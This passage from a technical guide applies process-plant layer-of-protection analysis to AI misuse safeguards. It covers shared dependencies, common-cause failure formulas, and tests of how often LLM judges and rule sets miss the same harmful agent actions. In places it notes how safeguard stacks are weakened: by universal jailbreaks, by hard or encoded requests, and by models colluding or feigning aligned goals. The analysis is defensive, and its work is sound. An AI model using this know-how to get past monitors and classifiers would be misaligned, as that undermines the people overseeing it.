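Shared labels can both cause a failure and hide it. In the map above, model M labels training examples as harmful or harmless for both refusal training and the classifier. If M wrongly labels a technique harmless, both safeguards are trained to allow it. If M also grades the red team's results, it will label the dangerous answer harmless, and the red team's figures will not show the miss.

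Kim and colleagues found this kind of error when they used models to mark other models' answers. A judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time, but a more accurate Llama model only 67% of the time.

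Human experts can catch these errors by labelling a random sample before they see the model's labels. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the model's label first is no longer an independent check on it.

### Hosting, credentials and staff

If a classifier and a monitoring system run on the same servers, one outage can stop both. During the outage, a system that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks every request until the safeguards return. Engineers can check which kind they have by switching off the classifier in a test environment and sending a harmful request.

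Shared credentials let one stolen or misused login disable several safeguards. An exemption list has the same effect without a theft if adding a customer to it turns off both the classifier and the monitoring. In process plants, the equivalent is a valve that isolates a safety device for maintenance. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) cites company studies in which pressure relief valves had a failure probability between 0.001 and 0.02. The probability that somebody had left a nearby isolation valve closed was between 0.01 and 0.04, so a closed isolation valve could be a more likely cause of failure than the relief valve itself.

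The remedy is to require separate logins for each safeguard and a second person's approval for exemptions. The logs should then record who switched off which safeguard, and for how long. An exemption that disables two safeguards belongs in both safeguards' columns of the map.

Safeguards can fail together when the staff who run them are tired, overworked or share a misunderstanding. For example, a surge of alerts might overwhelm the review team while it is hearing appeals from rejected customers. Bridges and Dowell, who helped write the 2001 CCPS book, say that analysts may not count any work group more than once in a scenario. A different person on the same shift usually doesn't count as independent either. The company in the map could move identity appeals to another team that does not see the reviewers' decisions.

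### Monitoring that starts from a classifier's flags

The invented company's monitoring team reviews only the conversations that its classifier flags. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of campaigns completely and the team fails to stop 30% of the campaigns it reviews. The joint failure probability is at least 5%, because the team never reviews the campaigns that the classifier misses, however well it handles the rest. Multiplying the two rates as if the safeguards were independent would give only 1.5%.

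Monitoring still helps against an actor who is looking for a jailbreak, because the search will probably trigger flags and the team may ban the account before the actor finds one. Monitoring offers no protection against someone who arrives with a jailbreak that already works. The analyst therefore needs to know how the actor in the scenario gets a jailbreak, and should give the monitoring no separate credit if the actor can buy one.

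A test can easily miss this dependence. If the developer evaluates monitoring on cases from its own alert queue, the classifier has already flagged every case, so the detection rate will look much better than it is. The developer can reveal the problem by counting how many past bans began with something other than a classifier flag, and by running a planted campaign that uses a jailbreak known to defeat the classifier.

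To reduce the dependence, the monitoring needs a separate signal, such as outside reports, links between accounts or a random sample of unflagged conversations. A small sample gives limited protection. If staff review a random 1% of conversations, they have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one from a campaign of 20.

Retraining can make the problem permanent. Many developers retrain their classifiers on the misuse they find. If they find it only through the classifier's own flags, the new training data will contain more of what the classifier already catches and little of what it misses.

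### Overlap judged by argument

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, carried out a qualitative version of this exercise for alignment techniques, which aim to stop an AI system from causing harm through its own behaviour. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of using the technique.
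- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in development to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in other areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

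Three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids two of the seven conditions and that the others avoid only one each.

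Debate and representation engineering are a less similar pair. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, while representation engineering changes a model's internal activity. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both, and it threatens six of the seven techniques. They suggest more research on combining the two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

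Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They reached these judgements by argument and did not measure how often any two techniques fail together. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. In the table, they rate iterated amplification, in which a human divides a task among weaker AI systems, as having no weakness to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Two careful people could easily rate the same techniques differently.

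It would likewise be sensible for two analysts to complete a dependence map separately and discuss the differences. A shared entry can justify withholding credit for independence until someone measures the overlap. Analysts may overlook what the safeguards share, so an empty row does not justify granting that credit.

### Two functions on one controller

Process safety engineers have had to decide how to count functions that share equipment. A typical control function has a sensor, a controller that interprets the signal, and a valve or other device that acts. Two functions may have separate sensors and valves but use the same controller. *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs*, from The Petro Solutions, summarises the two approaches given in the 2001 CCPS book.

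The strict approach, Approach A, assumes that if one function fails, every other function on the same controller has failed too, so the analyst credits only one of them. The lenient approach, Approach B, assumes that the fault probably lies in a sensor or valve and allows credit for a second function if there is evidence that the controller is reliable. If each function has a PFD of 0.1, the pair has a PFD of 0.1 under the strict approach and 0.01 under the lenient one.

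The lenient approach depends on controllers failing much less often than the parts around them. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, a conference abstract, puts the difference at a factor of 100 or more. If the controller causes only 1% of each function's failures, the two functions fail together on about 1.1% of demands, which is close to the result of multiplying their failure rates. If a shared part causes half of each function's failures, they fail together on about 5% of demands, and the second function adds little protection.

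Even in plants, analysts often apply the lenient approach too freely. The Process Improvement Institute (2026) says in a poster that most companies count the control system too many times and get a false sense of independence. Bridges and colleagues now require separate sensors, processors, input and output cards, and valves before two functions in a control system can both count. The functions may share only the backplane, the board the cards plug into.

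They also describe organisations that split one safety function on paper. The function had two sensors and two valves on a shared controller, and it became two functions with one sensor and one valve each. The calculated PFD fell, although the equipment had not changed. A developer would make the same mistake by using one model to check both requests and answers and counting it as two independent classifiers.

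Applied to safeguards, the strict approach counts all those that rely on the same model as one. This includes copies of the model with different prompts, smaller models trained to imitate it, and models fine-tuned from a common base. A second copy of a classifier protects against a server crash, but both copies will misjudge the same request. Kenexis similarly says that a plant controller on hot standby, ready to take over from the main one, does not count as redundancy.

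The lenient approach can also become a rule, with a condition to match each of those in the plant.

| Lenient rule in a plant | Lenient rule for safeguards that share a model |
|---|---|
| Performance data show that the controller rarely fails | Tests under attack show that the shared model causes few of either safeguard's failures |
| Each function has its own sensor and its own valve | Each safeguard has its own triggering signal and its own way to stop the actor |
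| The owner restricts access to the controller | The developer restricts changes to the model and retests both safeguards after each one |
| At most two functions count | At most two safeguards count |
| Only one counts if a controller failure started the scenario | Only one counts if the scenario starts with a jailbreak for the shared model |

The first condition will usually be the hardest to meet. A plant's controller follows fixed instructions, and most failures happen in other parts of the system. In a safeguard, attackers try to corrupt the model's judgement, so the model is probably the part most likely to fail. An analyst should therefore use the strict rule for a shared model unless there is evidence to the contrary. The lenient rule is better suited to simpler shared parts, such as a server cluster that fails closed.

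A safeguard that relies on the model it protects needs particular care. HSE quotes a clause of the British edition of IEC 61511 that bars a safety system from using a control-system device whose failure could both create the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. A model that reviews its own answers for harmful content poses much the same problem, because one jailbreak could make it write a harmful answer and then approve it.

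Under the strict rule, the invented company has at most two independent layers. Refusal training, the classifier and monitoring all depend on M, so together they count as one layer. The identity check can count as a second once another team hears the appeals, if the check is relevant to the scenario and passes the other tests for credit. If the company wants credit for partial independence among the safeguards that depend on M, then under Bridges and colleagues' rule LOPA no longer applies, and the analyst needs a fault tree or an event tree, which are diagrams that trace how combinations of failures lead to harm.

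## Calculate how often dependent safeguards fail together

An analyst who wants partial credit for safeguards that share a model, a policy or a team has to estimate how often they fail on the same demand. In the LOPA formula, this joint failure probability replaces the product of the separate probabilities:

f = F × P(all layers fail)

How closely an analyst can estimate it depends on what the developer knows about the layers' failures.

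### Separate failure probabilities only

Joint failure cannot be more common than the failure of any one layer, because a demand that defeats all the layers also defeats that one. So, whatever the layers share:

P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a control system for generative AI that could enable catastrophic harm, uses this bound for detectors whose dependence is unknown. Three layers with failure probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 fail together on at most 5% of demands. Using the bound means crediting only the best layer. Its only requirement is that all the probabilities describe the same demands, so a failure probability for novices cannot be combined with one for experts.

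If the three layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, giving a 0.1% chance that all three fail together. That chance could also be zero, if no demand ever defeats all three. The separate probabilities are compatible with both answers.

The chain rule of probability gives the exact figure. If M₁ means that layer 1 fails, and so on, then:

P(all fail) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₁ and M₂) × …

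Every term after the first has to be estimated from demands that got past the earlier layers. Suppose the best of the three layers misses 5% of demands, the next misses half of those, and the last misses 80% of the demands that got past both. The joint failure probability is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2%, which is 20 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

Dependence matters much less when every part has to *work*. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider AI agents that are safe only if three separate guarantees all hold. The chance that n parts all work is at least the sum of their separate chances minus (n − 1). If monitoring needs a log, an alert queue and a ban tool, which work for 99%, 98% and 97% of campaigns, then all three work for at least 94%. Assuming independence also gives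 about 94%. An analyst can therefore worry less about dependence between the steps inside a reliable layer than about dependence between layers.

### The correlation between two layers

For two layers, one extra number gives the exact answer. Let b₁ equal 1 when layer 1 fails on a demand and 0 when it stops the demand, and define b₂ in the same way for layer 2. The average of b₁ is p₁ and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). The product b₁b₂ equals 1 only when both layers fail, so its average is the joint failure probability. Covariance is this average minus p₁p₂, and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

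P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two layers each fail on 10% of demands and the correlation between their failures is 0.4, both fail on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%, of demands. The pair has a risk reduction factor of about 22, while independent layers would have a factor of 100.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to jailbreak defences. They note that a correlated second layer is still worth having if it blocks anything the first lets through. In the example, the second layer stops 54% of the demands that get past the first, compared with 90% if the layers were independent.

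A correlation of 0.4 between safeguard failures is realistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automated checks on 560 proposed actions by AI agents that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed 5.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.43, even though nobody was trying to defeat the judges.

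The same correlation does more damage when the layers are better. The table uses a correlation of 0.1.

| Failure probability of each layer | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with correlation 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 101 |

Two layers that each fail with probability p will fail together at most twice as often as independent layers would only if the correlation between their failures, ρ, is at most p/(1 − p). For layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands, that limit is about 0.001. A developer would have to test millions of demands to show a correlation that low, so it is very hard to verify that two highly reliable layers are independent.

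Correlations are also easy to misread when the layers' failure probabilities differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the correlation cannot reach 1 in that case, and Yang gives the largest possible value for p₁ ≤ p₂:

ρ_max = √[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))]

For layers that fail 1% and 10% of the time, the maximum correlation between their failures is about 0.30. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses and adds no protection, even though a report might describe 0.30 as a weak correlation.

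The correlation in the formula is between misses on the same input. A rank correlation between two classifiers' scores, like the one Cunningham and colleagues reported, cannot replace it. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the formula assumes both layers receive the same input at the same time. Real safeguards often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives.

An analyst also has to apply the formula to the right unit. Suppose two classifiers check the same request, each misses 0.005 of harmful requests, and an actor makes 200 independent tries. Each classifier lets at least one request through in 63% of campaigns. Multiplying these figures gives 40%, but this is wrong because a single request has to get past both classifiers. The analyst should first find the joint miss rate for a request and then convert it to a campaign:

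- If the classifiers are independent, they both miss 0.000025 of requests, and about 0.5% of campaigns succeed.
- If the correlation is 0.4, they both miss about 0.002 of requests, and about 33% of campaigns succeed.

For safeguards that act on a whole campaign, such as account monitoring, failures and their correlation should be measured per campaign from the start.

### An event that defeats every layer

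Sometimes the analyst cannot measure a correlation but can name an event that would disable everything, such as the theft of a login that controls all the safeguards. Eslamimehr derives a bound for this situation. Call the event B and suppose that it affects at most a share γ of demands. In the worst case, every layer fails whenever B occurs. On all other demands, suppose that the layers fail independently with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Adding the two cases gives:

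P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂…εₙ

If γ is 0.01 and each layer otherwise fails 10% of the time, the bound is 0.0199 for two layers, 0.0110 for three and 0.0101 for four. Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the bound stays above 0.01.

To show that the probability of joint failure is below a target δ, the developer therefore first has to get γ below δ. The product of the other failure probabilities must then be at most (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). With a target of 0.005 and a γ of 0.004, three layers that each have a failure probability of 0.1 are just enough. With a γ of 0.006, even perfect layers would not be enough, and the developer has to make the shared event rarer or stop it from affecting every layer. Eslamimehr recommends different vendors, training data and kinds of input for this reason.

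The paper suggests no value for γ and says a developer has to measure it. The dependence map lists candidate events, and if several of them could defeat all the layers, the sum of their probabilities is an upper limit for γ. Each probability has to be the share of campaigns that take place during the event. If the safeguards are down for one hour in 1,000 but attackers can see the outage, far more than one campaign in 1,000 may take place during it.

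A universal jailbreak can also be such an event. If one actor in 200 has a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard built on a model, γ is at least 0.005 for those safeguards. An identity check does not read the conversation, so the jailbreak does not defeat it. The analyst should apply the bound to the safeguards the jailbreak defeats and treat the identity check as a separate layer.

The bound also depends on the layers being independent whenever B does not occur. If some requests are hard for every layer to stop, the true rate of joint failure can exceed the bound.

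### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe the same problem from the point of view of one component. The beta factor, β, is the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. For two layers with the same failure probability p, the common cause accounts for βp. Each layer also fails separately with probability (1 − β)p, so:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

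If each layer fails with probability p = 0.01 and a common cause accounts for a fraction β = 0.1 of its failures, both layers fail together with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. If the layers failed independently, the probability would be 0.0001, so the common cause makes joint failure about 11 times as likely. The term βp corresponds to γ in Eslamimehr's bound. For two reliable layers that fail equally often, β is also close to the correlation between their failures.

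*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier study of safety equipment that found beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. If two layers each fail with probability 0.01, this range gives a joint failure probability of about 0.0008 to 0.004, which is 8 to 40 times the figure under independence. The earlier study also considered a system of three components that fails if any two of them fail. To keep the system's failure probability below 0.001, each component had to fail less than 0.5% of the time when the study allowed for common causes, compared with 1.8% under independence.

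Littlewood warns that β may rise as individual layers improve, because work on a single component may leave the common causes in place. An earlier estimate of β may therefore be too low. Suppose a developer patches two classifiers, reducing the share of requests each misses from 0.01 to 0.002, but the patches don't affect the 0.001 that both miss for a shared reason. β rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and joint failure remains about 0.001. An analyst who kept β at 0.1 would estimate joint failure at 0.0002. Littlewood found little hard evidence about how β changes in practice.

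Nuclear engineers estimate factors of this kind by counting failures. A manual from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes how staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' event reports and equipment failure records for failures with a common cause, and enter them in a database. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, explain how the counts become probabilities. For a group of m similar components, the alpha factor is:

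α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed. Suppose pairs of pumps had 100 failure events, and both pumps failed in three of them. Then α₂ is 0.03. Those 100 events include 103 pump failures, six of them in double failures, so β is 6/103, or about 0.058. An analyst who used α₂ as β would understate joint failure by almost half.

The factors depend on the equipment and the cause of failure. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of about 0.011 for all causes and 0.035 for environmental causes such as heat or debris. The starting estimates for strainers, before engineers add data on specific equipment, are also two to three times the general ones. A value for pumps is therefore a poor guide even to other equipment in the same plant, and there is no reason to apply it to classifiers.

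These records are becoming rarer as plants become more reliable. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and the whole group failed completely in just two of those 13. Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make and suggest engineers may need a new method.

AI developers have no comparable database, so for now an analyst can work backwards from the target. If two layers each fail on 0.01 of demands, and the target allows both to fail together on at most 0.002 of demands, β can be at most about 0.19. The developer then has to show that fewer than a fifth of one layer's failures have a cause that also defeats the other.

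### Requests that are hard for every layer

Hard requests can make safeguards fail together even when no single event connects them, as in the model that Ghanem uses. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived that model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Their argument applies equally to classifiers that separate teams build to the same brief.

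Let θ(x) be the share of all the classifiers such teams might build that would miss request x. This is the difficulty of the request. If a team's classifier is a random draw from that population, its miss rate is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Two teams that work separately make two independent draws, so both of their classifiers miss request x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all requests gives:

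P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product of the two miss rates, and the second is the variance of the difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every request is equally hard.

Suppose one request in ten is hard and classifiers miss it with probability 0.91, while they miss each of the others with probability 0.01. Each classifier then misses 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1 of requests. The probability that both miss is:

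0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.083

So the pair misses 8.3% of requests, although multiplying their individual miss rates gives 1%. When one classifier misses a request, the request has a 91% chance of being a hard one, which the other classifier will probably miss too. A third classifier from the same population would reduce the joint miss rate only to 7.5%.

If difficulty varies little, safeguards fail together only slightly more often than they would if they were independent. Eckhardt and Lee imagine two coins tossed under the same condition, which is chosen at random from two. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% for independent coins that each land tails half the time.

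Difficulty can vary widely between demands even when the average failure rate is low. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of demands cause no failures and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands on average. Two programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Misuse safeguards may well follow this pattern, missing almost no plain requests but many requests of a few unusual kinds.

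The averages also depend on which requests people send. In the example with 0.91, an attacker who sends only hard requests gets past both classifiers 83% of the time. The classifiers fail independently on those requests, so a test of only hard requests would find a correlation of zero. An analyst therefore has to report the joint failure rate along with any correlation, and the mix of requests used to measure them.

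Littlewood and colleagues point out that the model gives an average over all the pairs that teams might have built, so one particular pair may do better or worse. Nor can anyone measure θ(x) directly without building many versions. For two existing layers, they suggest dividing demands into classes and testing each layer on each class. If sᵢ is the share of demands in class i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the layers' failure probabilities there, independence within each class gives:

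P(both fail) = s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + …

The table applies this to two invented classifiers. Its last column uses the smaller of their two miss rates in each class, which is the highest rate at which both could fail together.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | A misses | B misses | Both miss, if independent within the class | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
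| Other languages | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Encoded text | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All requests | 1.0 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.061 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates would give 0.006. From separate tests of A and B on each class, the developer can calculate that the pair probably misses at least 0.022 of requests and certainly no more than 0.061. Littlewood and colleagues treat the lower figure as the best result a developer may claim, because some requests within each class will be harder than others. If attackers learn to send only encoded text, the range becomes 0.20 to 0.40.

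### Layers built by different methods

The teams in Eckhardt and Lee's model all draw from one population, so the same requests are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each team to use a different method. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure probability becomes:

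P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the requests that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose again that one request in ten is hard for each method, and that each method misses its hard requests with probability 0.91 and all others with probability 0.01.

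| Overlap between the two sets of hard requests | Both layers miss |
|---|---|
| Complete | 8.3% |
| Half | 4.2% |
| None | 0.19% |

If no request is hard for both layers, the pair misses about a fifth as many requests as independent layers would. An attacker also gains less by choosing requests carefully, because even the best choice gets past both layers less than 1% of the time. But if half of the hard requests are hard for both layers, the pair misses over four times as many as independent layers would.

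Two of the layers in Yang's data work very differently. A set of fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text missed 13.4% of the actions, and one of the language-model judges missed 10.5%. Both layers missed the same 1.3% of actions, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Pairing this judge with the rules worked better than pairing it with the second judge, even though the rules alone missed more actions than the second judge did. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that none of them matched, so the result may not hold under attack.

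Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from experiments and found a positive one for Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one only in another experiment, which the later review calls rather contrived. A developer should therefore expect different methods to reduce the overlap in failures, but should claim a joint failure rate below the product of the separate rates only if a joint test shows it.

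A different method can also be too weak to help. Suppose method A has the difficulties in the example, so that two A layers both miss 8.3% of requests. Method B is equally likely to miss any request, but it misses 90% of them. An A layer and a B layer would both miss 9% of requests, even though their failures are independent. Littlewood and Miller show that if the methods are equally good and any one layer can stop a request, it is best to spread the layers as evenly as possible over the methods. With five layers and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

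### Three or more layers

Correlations between pairs of layers do not determine how often three layers fail together. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe joint failure and criticised an earlier model that used pairs to calculate how often larger groups fail together.

The joint failures of pairs do set limits, however. Three layers cannot all fail more often than any two of them do. If P₁₂ is the probability that layers 1 and 2 both fail, then:

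P(all three fail) ≤ min(P₁₂, P₁₃, P₂₃)

There is also a lower limit. If layer 1 fails with probability p₁, its joint failures with layer 2 and with layer 3 both have to fit within p₁. Any excess has to be overlap:

P(all three fail) ≥ P₁₂ + P₁₃ − p₁

The same formula holds with layer 2 or layer 3 in place of layer 1. The analyst uses the largest of the three results, or zero if all three are negative.

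The table shows what these limits mean for three layers that each fail 10% of the time.

| What the analyst knows about the pairs | Least that all three fail | Most that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10% |
| Each pair fails together on 8.3% of demands | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| Each pair fails together on 4.6% | 0 | 4.6% |
| Each pair fails together on 1%, as if independent | 0 | 1% |

In the last row, every pair of layers looks independent and multiplying the three failure rates gives 0.1%. The true rate at which all three fail together could be ten times as high if one shared weakness defeated all three on 1% of demands and no other demand defeated more than one. Testing every pair can therefore support the joint failure rate of the best pair, but it does not justify multiplying that rate by the third layer's failure rate.

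An analyst can set an upper limit on a stack's miss rate by measuring how often one good pair of its layers misses the same action. On Yang's 560 actions, the fixed rules and one judge both missed the same seven. A stack that adds more judges to those two layers can miss at most those seven, however similar the judges are. The exact 95% confidence interval for the pair's miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%, so a cautious analyst would use 2.6% as the limit for similar actions.

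An analyst can choose a formula from the data that the developer already has.

| Formula | Data it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest single probability | Each layer's failure probability | An upper limit, whatever the dependence |
| Product | Each layer's failure probability and evidence of independence | An estimate that is too low if the layers tend to fail together |
| Chain rule | Each layer's failure probability on demands that got past the earlier layers | The exact figure |
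| Correlation | Two failure probabilities and the correlation of failures on the same demands | The exact figure for two layers |
| Common-cause bound | The share of demands that a shared event affects, and each layer's failure probability otherwise | An upper limit, if the layers are otherwise independent |
| Beta factor | Each layer's failure probability and the share of its failures that have a common cause | An estimate for two similar layers |
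| Eckhardt and Lee | How difficulty varies across demands, for one method | The average for layers built separately by that method |
| Littlewood and Miller | How difficulty varies across demands, for each method | The average for layers built by different methods |
| Sum over classes | Each layer's failure probability in each class of demand, and the share of demands in each class | The lowest figure a developer should claim without a joint test |
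| Limits from pairs | The joint failure probability of at least one pair for the upper limit, and of two pairs for the lower | A range for three layers |

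## Test whether safeguards miss the same inputs

Most formulas for joint failure need data that testing each safeguard separately cannot provide. The most direct way to get this data is to run all the safeguards on the same harmful inputs and count the inputs they all miss.

### Count the joint misses

1. Collect harmful inputs as for a test of a single classifier. The people who label them should not see the safeguards' verdicts first.
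2. Decide what counts as a miss, including what happens when a safeguard asks for human review.
3. Run every safeguard on every input, even if an earlier safeguard would have blocked that input in production. Otherwise the later ones have no verdict on it.
4. Record each verdict with the safeguard's threshold and model version.
5. Count the inputs that each safeguard missed and the inputs that all of them missed.
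6. Multiply the separate miss rates by each other and by the number of inputs. This is the number of joint misses to expect if the safeguards fail independently.
7. Put an exact binomial interval around the joint miss rate.

Every safeguard has to receive the same text because, according to Alotaibi and Ahmed, attacking each one with its own tailored prompt shows only which harmful topics get past all of them.

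*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) includes a small comparison of which harmful responses two safeguards miss. Jev, a safety judge for use in training other models, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama-Guard-3, a widely used safety classifier, confidently passed 29 at a comparable setting. If their errors were independent, they would share about three misses (30 × 29 / 267). They shared 15, so Llama-Guard-3 missed half of what Jev missed.

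### Rules and judges for AI agents

The most detailed test so far is Yang's study of October 2026. An AI agent can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so some systems check each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested five such checks on 1,119 actions. According to the labels, the checks should block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. Yang counted misses only on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

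The actions came from three collections:

- The tuning set had 300 actions, which the rules' developers had used while writing them.
- The follow-up set had 630 actions, which the same project wrote later. When one exposed a gap in the rules, the developers added a rule.
- The unfamiliar set had 189 actions in areas such as cloud systems and databases, which the standard rules did not target.

One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action without using a language model. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each layer could answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review" (send the action to a person).

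The judges did not see the human-written descriptions of the actions, because 126 of the 560 contained a word that gave the threat away. A DeepSeek judge let through seven harmful actions in the unfamiliar set without the descriptions, but none with them.

The table gives the full counts for the two pairs of layers mentioned earlier, with "review" counted as a catch.

| Pair | First misses | Second misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | Interval for the joint miss rate |
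|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 (10.5%) | 59 (10.5%) | 29 (5.2%) | 6.2 (1.1%) | 3.5% to 7.4% |
| Rules and Opus | 75 (13.4%) | 59 (10.5%) | 7 (1.3%) | 7.9 (1.4%) | 0.5% to 2.6% |

The interval for the two judges lies entirely above the rate that independence predicts, while the interval for the rules and Opus includes that rate. Yang found a statistically significant correlation in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge.

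This test covered agents' actions, not people's requests to a chat model. It had no attacker to change an action after seeing how the layers responded, so the figures describe only how often the layers miss the same actions in these collections.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, all with the same typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack:

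n_mult = ln(P_joint) / ln(g), where g = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

P_joint is the share of harmful inputs that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. If n layers fail independently, n_mult equals n.

For Haiku and Opus, both miss rates are 59/560, so g is 0.105. The joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052:

n_mult = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32

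The two judges therefore count as about 1.3 independent layers. The same calculation for Jev and Llama-Guard-3 also gives about 1.3. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and the joint miss rate is 0.0125, which gives 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means the pair shared slightly fewer misses than two independent layers would.

The measure has a floor, which it reaches when the other layers miss everything that the best layer misses:

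floor = ln(smallest p) / ln(g)

If all the layers have the same miss rate, the floor is 1. The floor rises when their miss rates differ, so n_mult can be high even for a pair with little independence. Yang also tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the harmful actions. When the blocklist was paired with a judge, the floor was between 1.83 and 1.88, so the pairs' scores of 1.91 to 1.97 don't show that the two layers were almost independent. An analyst should always report the floor with the score.

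The next table uses Yang's strict count, in which "review" is a miss.

| Stack | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor | Harmful actions missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 27 to 53 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 | 32 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 | 19 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 | 7 to 14 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 | 2 |

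The rules combined with any single judge let fewer harmful actions through than all four judges together. The score for the full stack depends on only two joint misses, and its 95% interval runs from 2.14 to 3.81.

Adding a judge from another vendor helped little. Pairs of Claude judges scored between 1.22 and 1.32, and pairs of a GPT-5.5 judge and a Claude judge scored between 1.34 and 1.44. Even that small gain is doubtful, because Yang had no record of the GPT-5.5 judge's exact version or settings. The DeepSeek judge, for which Yang had complete records, scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with the other judges on 431 of the harmful actions, and 1.83 when paired with the rules.

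A large panel of judges can also provide far fewer independent votes than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a panel of nine language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for effective sample size gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

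### What a layer adds to the others

Developers usually report how accurate a safeguard is by itself. Yang compared that accuracy with what each layer added to a stack of three judges. The stacks let through between 19 and 32 harmful actions under the strict count, depending on which judges they contained.

| Layer added to three judges | Share it misses alone | Extra harmful actions it stops |
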